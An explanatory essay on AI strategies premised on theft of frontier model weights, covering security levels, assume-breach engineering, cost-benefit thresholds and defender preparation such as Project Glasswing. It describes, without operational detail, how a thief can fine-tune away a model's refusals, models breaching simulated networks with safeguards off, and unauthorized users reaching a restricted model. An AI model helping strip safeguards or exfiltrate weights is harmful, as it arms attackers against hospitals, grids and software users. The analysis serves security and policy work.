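# AI strategies that assume frontier model weights will be stolen

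## What stolen weights would mean and how exposed they are now

A handful of frontier developers, most of them American companies, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They store each model as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

Some people who work on AI safety and security plan for a rival state, usually China in their examples, to get such a file, or assume it already has one. People who share this assumption, the theft premise, give very different advice. Some want to prepare hospitals, banks and software makers for attackers who have frontier models, or to build safeguards that keep working inside a stolen copy. Some would publish the weights because they expect secrecy to fail anyway, while others would refuse to train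 a model they could not guard. Others argue that the premise calls for a treaty or for government control of development. Whether any of this advice is good depends first on what a thief would gain and how likely a theft is.

### What a thief gets

A language model does an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Software turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training is the search for weights that make these predictions good, and it accounts for most of the cost of having a model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 would take a single graphics chip thousands of years, and cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's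 Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Models and prices have changed a good deal since, but making a model still takes far more money and computing than using one, which is the reason to steal the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND lists only two other things the thief would need: chips to run the model, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The architecture takes little information to describe, many employees know it, and a competent engineer might work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief doesn't have to learn to manufacture anything, whereas someone who steals a jet engine design still has to learn how to cast the turbine blades. The supply of chips limits how many copies the thief can run at once, but it does not much delay the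 first one.

The developer's safeguards would not hold the thief back for long either. Developers run filters and monitoring on their own servers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but none of this applies to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Those refusals travel with the file, but a thief can undo them with further training on examples in which the model complies. This takes a tiny fraction of the data and computing used in the original training, because safety training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting weights from states, rated this loss of safeguards as far more damaging than the loss of the intellectual property.

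The developer also cannot get the copy back. If it later finds a fault in the model, it can correct, restrict or withdraw the version on its own machines, but not the stolen one. It may never notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. Even a government that agreed to delete a stolen model would struggle to prove that it had kept no second copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model whose leak the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Both models became public, whereas a spy service would probably keep a stolen model secret.

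### Theft, distillation, open release and leaked methods

People often use "stolen AI" to mean both the theft of weights and other ways a company's capabilities reach its rivals. The distinction matters because these problems have very different remedies.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require access to the weights. The copier sends the model a great many questions through ordinary accounts, then trains its own model to answer in a similar way. It must already have a model worth training and must pay for the training, and it gets only part of the original's ability. The developer can also hinder distillation by watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, but it can't cut off access to stolen weights.

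In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A rival state then has what a theft would have given it, but so do defenders, academics and small firms, and everyone knows when it happened, whereas a secret theft is known only to the thief. RAND saw no further value in guarding particular copies of a model once its weights are public. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported an estimate, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took from government testers, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. If that gap persists, a thief who takes a closed model gains some months over a rival who waits for a comparable public one.

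Training methods can leak too, and Thiergart considers them much harder to protect than weights, since a valuable one may be only a couple of lines of code. An engineer can simply memorize an architecture. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a company that monitors its data transfers has a chance of noticing when someone moves them. A rival that steals methods still needs chips and data to train a model, but the methods can make that model better, and the rival can use them again for the next one.

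The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned secrets of this kind. Prosecutors accused him in 2024 of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while he secretly worked for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that he allegedly pasted material into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and put them in his own cloud account. The files dealt with the data centres in which Google trains its models. Google did not confront him until December 2023. In January 2026 he was convicted of what Mint described as stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets to benefit China. An insider was thus able to take a large amount of material from one of the better-defended companies by fairly simple means, though the reported charges do not mention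 weights.

### How well the companies protect their weights

For its study RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff from frontier developers and from national security agencies, and then set out five security levels for weights. Each level takes its definition from the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easiest.
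- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disloyal employee.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable states.
- SL5: the operations to which those same states give top priority.

The gap between SL4 and SL5 thus has to do with how badly a state wants the weights, and it is prudent to assume that some state wants those of the world's best model very badly. SL5 is hard to reach. Thiergart expected it to involve measures such as isolating systems from outside networks, along with cooperation between industry and government, and she left open whether a company could still serve customers from such a setup.

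On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at level three or just below it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the newspaper called both companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and said the misuse that could follow was potentially catastrophic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also relayed the finding. Kim (2026), writing for the South Korean news agency Newspim, reported it alongside a US government statement from the same week that the two companies had developed technology that could affect the security of some encryption now in use.

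These accounts are second-hand and deserve less weight than a published audit would. The one in EconoTimes leaves out who the reviewers were and which defences they found inadequate. But the rating is in line with an older one. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, from informal contacts, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few attempting parts of SL4 and some much further behind. If both judgements are roughly right, protection improved rather little over a year and a half in which the models improved a great deal.

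Attackers have meanwhile acquired better tools. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no planted way in. Help Net Security put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An NCSC official therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

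Still, the test makes the theft premise more plausible than it was a year earlier, because work that used to take a skilled team may soon be within reach of many more attackers. AISI tested the model with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI pointed out, as the Ukrainian agency UNIAN reported, that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits. That is a fair answer for ordinary customers, but a thief with the weights could remove much of that protection and would then have something closer to the model AISI tested.

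Insiders could also steal weights, without any hacking from outside. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that he allegedly installed the device on or about 28 September and that OpenAI found it two days later. He has not been convicted. OpenAI said it had no indication at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It also said he had meant to place more recorders, and Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) adds that a specialist team found the first one while searching the room for surveillance equipment. An audio recorder cannot copy terabytes of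 weights, but it might well pick up a training method or the names of the people who control access to the weights. If the allegation is true, the case is evidence that insiders will take risks to spy on a frontier developer, but only indirect evidence about weight theft.

### Three readings of the premise

"Assume the weights will be stolen" can mean that theft is certain, that it is likely enough to plan on, or that it has already happened. People switch between these meanings, and the public evidence supports some better than others.

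The claim that theft is certain is too strong. It is based on the security levels. If the two companies are at about SL3, a top-priority operation by a leading state would probably succeed. But a security level only compares a company's defences with a class of attacker. It includes no date, and no estimate of whether a given state will mount the operation when it could instead distil the model, recruit staff or wait for an open release. Defences can also change. In 2025 Thiergart's task force, which has about 40 members from across the industry, set out to make SL5 available to American developers within three years, though it may well fail.

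The claim that theft has already happened is harder to assess, because a competent thief would keep it secret. Few thefts of weights have come to light, and the leaks that RAND cites ended up on the open internet. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says he is 90 per cent sure there are Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is one man's estimate, and even if he is right, the spies may not have stolen any weights.

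The opposite inference, that weights are safe because no copies have appeared, is no better. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at an AI company who was unconcerned because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. They heard the story from an insider who was repeating someone else's conversation, so it is weak evidence about that company, but the reasoning is bad whoever used it. A state that stole a model for espionage or military work would have good reason to hide it, so the absence of similar models is only weak evidence that no theft occurred.

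The remaining reading is that theft is likely enough to plan for, which requires much less evidence. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not a theft occurs, and averts harm worth *D* if one does. If the probability of theft is *p*, the precaution pays for itself on average when *pD* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C/D*. A programme to repair software in power grids that would avert ten times its own cost after a theft is therefore worthwhile if the chance of theft is above one in ten. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely from the public record. But two leading developers are reportedly two levels short of SL5, there has been a conviction for insider theft at a third company, and attack tools are getting better and cheaper by the month, so an estimate below one in ten over the next few years seems optimistic.

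How high *p* has to be depends on the strategy, and this threshold is often missing from arguments for these strategies. Preparing defenders can make sense even when *p* is fairly low. Publishing the weights because secrecy is hopeless requires a *p* close to 1, since publication gives up any chance that the weights would have stayed secret. Anyone who proposes acting now against a state because it already has the weights needs a kind of evidence that nobody has made public.

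## The assume-breach rule in cybersecurity and what carries over to AI

Security engineers often have to plan for losses they cannot prove, so they follow a rule called "assume breach" and design a system as if an attacker were already inside it. The assumption that model weights will be stolen seems to apply the same rule to AI, and it gains some credibility from the resemblance. But the rule was developed for things that an owner can replace or lock again after a loss, which is not possible with a weight file.

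### From captured codebooks to computer networks

The idea predates computers: in January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the code dictionaries, tables and machines that an army hands out. The key was a short secret, such as a word, that determined how officers used them for a given message.

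Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, argued that if many officers hold the same codebook, the army may lose it in any engagement that one of them joins, even if all of them are loyal. He recalled a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods and adopt one that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas, states the modern rule that the security of a cipher must lie in its keys alone and that the designer should consider everything else public knowledge. The designer may still keep the method private, but must not rely on its secrecy.

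The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same assumption into a theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He described a cipher as a family of transformations, with the key determining which one turns the message into coded text. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. If the cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, the enemy still faces 26!, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, possible keys. Shannon made the assumption partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and he also defended it as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since an enemy will find out any system eventually. He added that a cipher with only one key gives no secrecy, because the enemy then has everything the intended reader has.

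The US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly took a similar view of whole computer networks in December 2010. Debora Plunkett, who led its work on protecting sensitive government systems, told a security forum that nothing was "secure" any more and that the agency had to build its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in. Fox News reported her as saying that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. The technology journalist Wayne Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, saw little new in this, because good security design had always allowed for break-ins. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, went further at the same forum and said that an outside inspection had found every major computer system penetrated. His claim deserves some skepticism, because by then he ran the intelligence business of a consultancy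 that might well gain from such alarm.

Most organisations used to rely mainly on a guarded perimeter. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares such trust to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mingle freely in the terminal. An attacker who gets past the firewall can likewise move from machine to machine. The US Defense Department had worked on an alternative called "black core", and an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the weakness of perimeters in 2004. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later named the alternative zero trust. Under zero trust, being on the internal network gives nobody any rights. The system checks the person and the device before opening each resource, and it grants only the access the task requires.

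NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) told engineers to assume that a breach was inevitable or had probably already happened. An executive order now requires US government agencies to adopt zero trust. The Defense Department's strategy for doing so contains 152 activities, which NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges in five phases.

### One break-in, with and without the rule

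The NSA describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over an employee's device through a flaw in its software. Suppose the employee is a billing clerk at a hospital with a million patient records. On a network that trusts its own machines, the attacker uses the clerk's password, maps the other machines, gets an administrator's rights, copies all the records and leaves himself a way back in.

An engineer who assumes breach divides the network in advance. The clerk's laptop can reach the billing server but not the machines that hold scans, prescriptions or backups, so the attacker starts without access to most of the hospital's systems. The engineer also limits the clerk's account, which can open only one department's invoices, perhaps 20,000 of them, and cannot install software or create users.

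The hospital also monitors what happens inside its network. The clerk normally opens 60 invoices a day, so an alarm goes off when her account opens 200 in the middle of the night, and the staff on duty cut the connection. They cancel her password, wipe the laptop and restore it from a clean copy. Because they have rehearsed this, it takes a morning, which leaves the attacker little time to find another way in.

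The attacker has still read 200 invoices, and the hospital cannot undo that. In its own version of the case, NSA concedes that some compromise occurs. So even in ordinary computing, the rule limits a loss of secrets but cannot reverse it. It works because the engineer has split the secrets up, so that any one break-in exposes few of them, and because the hospital can shut the attacker out before he gets more.

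### Why the rule fails once the weights are gone

Almost all of this carries over to an AI company whose weights have not yet been copied. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role, encrypting them and monitoring their versions. NSA's advice to block unapproved outgoing connections suits weights especially well because the files are so large. Engineers who work this way assume that an attacker is already inside the network, and they try to stop him from taking anything out. Strategies that assume theft start one step later, after the attacker has taken the weights.

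By then the hospital's measures are of no use. The developer cannot limit the loss to a small part of the model, because one copy of the file contains all of it. It cannot revoke access either. In the design that Rose and colleagues describe, a gate stands in front of each resource and an administrator can close it mid-session, but the thief runs the model on his own machines, where the developer has no gate. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders such as the general public, and a foreign intelligence service is even less likely to accept them. The developer's monitoring also covers only its own servers.

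Recovery also fails when weights are stolen. After the break-in at the hospital, the clerk's new password made the stolen one useless, just as a new cipher key makes a stolen key useless. A developer can train a new model, but the old one will still work for the thief. The thief is like the enemy in Shannon's cipher with a single key, who has everything the rightful owner has. Backups do not help, because the developer never lost its own copy. In 2010, according to Fox News, Plunkett said that the NSA thought of its task as keeping systems available and intact rather than "secure". After a theft of weights, the developer's model is still available and intact, but the developer no longer has sole possession of it, and no recovery plan can restore that.

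For stolen weights, the closest equivalent to changing a key is obsolescence. If public models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, as British government testers estimated, a stolen model soon loses its advantage over what anyone can download. This helps protect a commercial or military lead, but does much less to contain dangerous knowledge. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so when better models exist, unless the grid's operators have fixed the weakness. Kerckhoffs faced a similar argument from officers who thought a cipher good enough if it held for three or four hours, since orders in war are soon out of date. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him.

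In Kerckhoffs's terms, weights are much more like a codebook than a key. They are bulky, they sit on the machines that serve customers, and their owner cannot make a captured copy useless. Kerckhoffs's answer was to choose a method whose capture would do little harm. A developer that follows this approach has to act before the theft. It can leave out a dangerous capability or not train the model at all. It can try to limit what the model will do for a thief, with safeguards that survive retraining. Or it can help others prepare, so that there are fewer weaknesses for a stolen model to exploit. The developer can do any of this and still guard the weights, just as Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside their older perimeter defences.

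### How likely theft has to be

In cryptography, a designer who assumes the enemy knows the cipher can still rely on the key, and loses little if the assumption is wrong. Zero trust is more demanding. NSA warns that it takes significant resources and that administrators may tire of acting as if a breach were always under way, but the organisation still has a working network. A developer that decides against training an AI model because someone might steal it gives up the model's whole value. That loss is too large to justify by a rule of always assuming the worst, so the developer also has to consider how likely theft is.

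Let *V* be what a model is worth if its developer keeps it to itself, and *L* the total loss that a theft would cause, including any part of *V* that it destroys. Let *p* be the chance of theft. On average, building the model is then worth *V* − *pL*. If not building it is worth nothing either way, building pays only while

*p* < *V*/*L*.

This is the earlier threshold *C*/*D* for a precaution, where the precaution is to go without the model and its cost is *V*.

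If *V* = 10 and *L* = 40, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of theft, building is worth 10 − 4 = 6. With a 40 per cent chance, it is worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the developer should not build, even though the weights will probably not be stolen. The argument for holding back therefore doesn't require theft to be certain. Someone who thinks theft is 40 per cent likely and someone who thinks it inevitable should make the same choice here.

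If *L* is smaller than *V*, even certain theft does not change the decision. With *V* = 10 and *L* = 5, the ratio *V*/*L* is 2, and no probability is that high. The developer of an ordinary translation model, for example, can go ahead even if it expects rivals to copy the model. The chance of theft affects the choice to build only if the model would do more harm once stolen than it would otherwise do good.

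The same calculation can be used to value measures short of giving up the model. At a 40 per cent chance of theft, better security that halves *p* raises the value of building from −6 to 2. Better preparation that halves *L* has the same effect. The formula therefore justifies neglecting security only if one believes that spending on it would barely change *p*.

The chance of theft means little without a time period. At a steady 3 per cent a month, the cumulative chance passes 25 per cent in the tenth month. Estimates of *L* probably differ even more than estimates of *p*. If one person puts *L* at 15 and another at 400, their thresholds are 67 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and better intelligence about Chinese hackers will not settle that disagreement. *L* should also count only the harm beyond what the thief could have done with public models, so it is smaller when public models are nearly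 as capable as the stolen one. Most of the harm may fall on outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses might put *L* at 5 when the true figure is 40, and so build a model that everyone else should oppose.

The largest omission is what a rival does if the developer holds back. The sum gives restraint a value of zero, as if the capability would then not exist anywhere. Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that the rival builds a comparable model by itself, and that this does extra harm *R* because the first developer has none. Holding back is then worth −*qR*, and building pays while

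*p* < (*V* + *qR*)/*L*.

If *q* is 50 per cent and *R* is 20, the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If *R* is 60 instead, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and the developer should build even if theft is almost certain. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether the rival could build the capability alone. If the rival could obtain it only by theft, *q* is close to zero and the threshold is back near 25 per cent. The developer's choice may also change *q*, since a rival that sees the developer stop might slow down or might hurry to take the lead.

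## Preparing defenders as if rivals already had the capability

A developer that trains a dangerous model despite the risk of theft can still reduce the loss *L* by leaving the thief less to attack. Once a model inside a company's laboratory can find unknown flaws in a bank's software, supporters of this approach want the bank and its government to act as if hostile states can already do the same and criminals will be able to within months. The worry about states depends on theft, but the worry about criminals would remain without it, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights.

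The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, expects AI policy to eventually resemble fraud prevention more than arms control. Banks assume that criminals have computers, so they look for suspicious payments instead of trying to restrict who has computers.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI may soon make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people will try, and that society isn't ready. She disagrees with their remedy, which is to keep models with these capabilities out of general circulation indefinitely.

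Her reason is that the cost of matching any given level of ability drops quickly once someone has reached it, even though the best models cost more to train each year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

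Toner concludes that governments can restrict access to frontier AI but not to a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips may limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but a rule against models that can help a novice hack the power grid has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

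She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She thinks developers can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for some months, and by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation begins before the model exists. Her argument is therefore not a reason to neglect the security of weights.

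Toner isn't confident that the buffer will be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse, not AI systems that escape human control or competition between states over who has the best model, so it addresses only part of the worry about a rival stealing a model.

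### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out what this preparation should include. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Most efforts to make advanced AI safe target the first two steps, and the paper lists stolen weights among the reasons those efforts can fail. Societal adaptation, the paper's term for intervening in the later steps, takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

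One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its systems:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company keeps its staff's contact details private, and the state threatens prosecution.
- Defence makes the attempt fail. The company trains its staff to spot such emails, and it lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
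- Remedy limits the damage after a success. If the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's files to a foreign state, false documents that the company planted among the real ones may mislead the buyer.

Avoidance works less well against a state with a stolen model, because a foreign intelligence service has little fear of prosecution and has the money and staff to get around most obstacles. Defence and remedy depend much less on who the attacker is. Repairing a flaw stops spies and criminals alike from using it, and a spare transformer restores power whoever caused the outage. Someone who takes theft seriously should therefore put more into defence and remedy than someone who worries only about criminals. Bernardi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that particular measures work.

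### What the approach asks of developers and governments

The developer has to test the model before adding safeguards, or with them switched off, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. Otherwise the test would miss what a thief could do after removing them.

The developer should then tell the government straight away. A commentary in Lawfare criticised American plans for government review because they concentrate on release, when some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use only internally. Theft makes this a bigger problem, since a spy can copy a model on the day training ends, perhaps months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Governments also have warnings to pass to companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports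 as the second most important measure for AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for security firms that could profit from the agenda.

Next, defenders get access to the model before the public does, and they find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Few of these measures need AI. The developer releases the model widely only when the defensive work is well advanced.

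The Chinese company Z.AI did a small version of this in August 2026. According to Ding and Anderson in Bloomberg, the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The largest trial of the approach so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix software flaws. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations were given access. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

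Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. Its skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A developer may therefore not know that a buffer has begun until it tests the model. The model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash machines over a network and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers fixed it, but at the time of the announcement 99 per cent of the serious flaws the model had found still had no fix.

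Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects:

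| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked for unfiltered reports. Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said that most maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day repair period and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also described a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

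Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when its model looks powerful. Outside evidence supports the claims about the model's ability better than it supports any claim that the world's software is now much safer. Independent security firms did most of the checking for the table, and about 90 per cent of what they checked was real. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks then in use. On the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restricting the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

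The restriction could not stop other companies from reaching the same level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers 16 days later, based on the release date given by the research group Epoch AI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains went beyond a single family of models. Holding back a model therefore gives defenders extra time only until a competitor releases a similar one.

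### How long the buffer is

The usual measure of the buffer is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching.

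Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which supports the first reason.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on a set of 70 short tasks. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

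AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer long attacks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. It does not predict whether open models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but still far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that puts the gap in cyber at six to seven months.

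Even six months gives defenders little time. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in its first week and the maintainer takes the full 90 days to fix it. With a four-month buffer, users have about three weeks to install the patch before attackers can download a comparable model. They may have less, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems "within hours, not days".

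Chinese developers may be giving defenders more time to prepare. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking skills of recent models and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest one, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

### When one state has no buffer

All these estimates measure when the general public can get a capability. A state that copies the weights on the day training ends can use the model as soon as it has set it up, though the buffer for everyone else stays the same. Since any state can download open-weight models, the open-weight gap is an upper limit on how far behind a state might be. The gap also becomes a poorer guide to China's abilities if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, because the government may still be able to use them.

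Suppose defenders repair a tenth of the original weak points each month. Criminals who get a comparable model after six months would find 40 per cent of them still open, while a state that stole the weights and was ready after one month would find 90 per cent open. By the sixth month, the state would also have lost most of its targets, except where it had already broken in and left itself a way back.

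Defenders also lose an advantage against a thief, who has the same model as they do, at least until the developer finishes the next one. Toner mentions the argument that whoever has the newest model can use it to block attacks made with older ones, and she thinks this can work to some extent.

Against a state that may already have the model, it is better to start with measures that help from the first day, even against flaws nobody has found. These include disconnecting systems that don't need internet access, keeping tested backups and practising how to run a hospital or a grid while part of its network is down, all of which the NCSC recommends. Patching takes months and deals with one flaw at a time, but it can do more against the criminals who come later.

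### Attackers who adapt faster than defenders

Some critics doubt that preparation can keep up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites one, Papadatos, who says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Gekker and colleagues similarly say that even where a fix exists, cost and a lack of staff can delay or prevent its use.

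The Mythos Preview results suggest that this is true of some defenders but not others. Mozilla controls its own code and could fix 271 flaws in one version of its browser. An unpaid maintainer with a queue of reports is in a much worse position, and a hospital that runs old equipment may never get a patch at all. The NCSC advises organisations to take offline any system they cannot patch or monitor, but a hospital may be unable to do that.

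The objection is stronger in biology, where defenders can't send out a software patch and a new vaccine has to be made and distributed before it protects anyone. Toner admits that some adaptations may be too hard to complete in time. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on what developers build and release, and don't claim it can replace them. If a capability would do enormous harm and no preparation would reduce that harm much, then *L* stays high and the argument for not training the model is as strong as before.

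### The risk of giving more people access

Early access also gives more people a chance to leak something. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from an AI training start-up. It reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

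The risk grows quickly with the number of partners. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. With 200 organisations, it is 87 per cent. Yet preparation works best when many defenders take part, including small ones with weak security.

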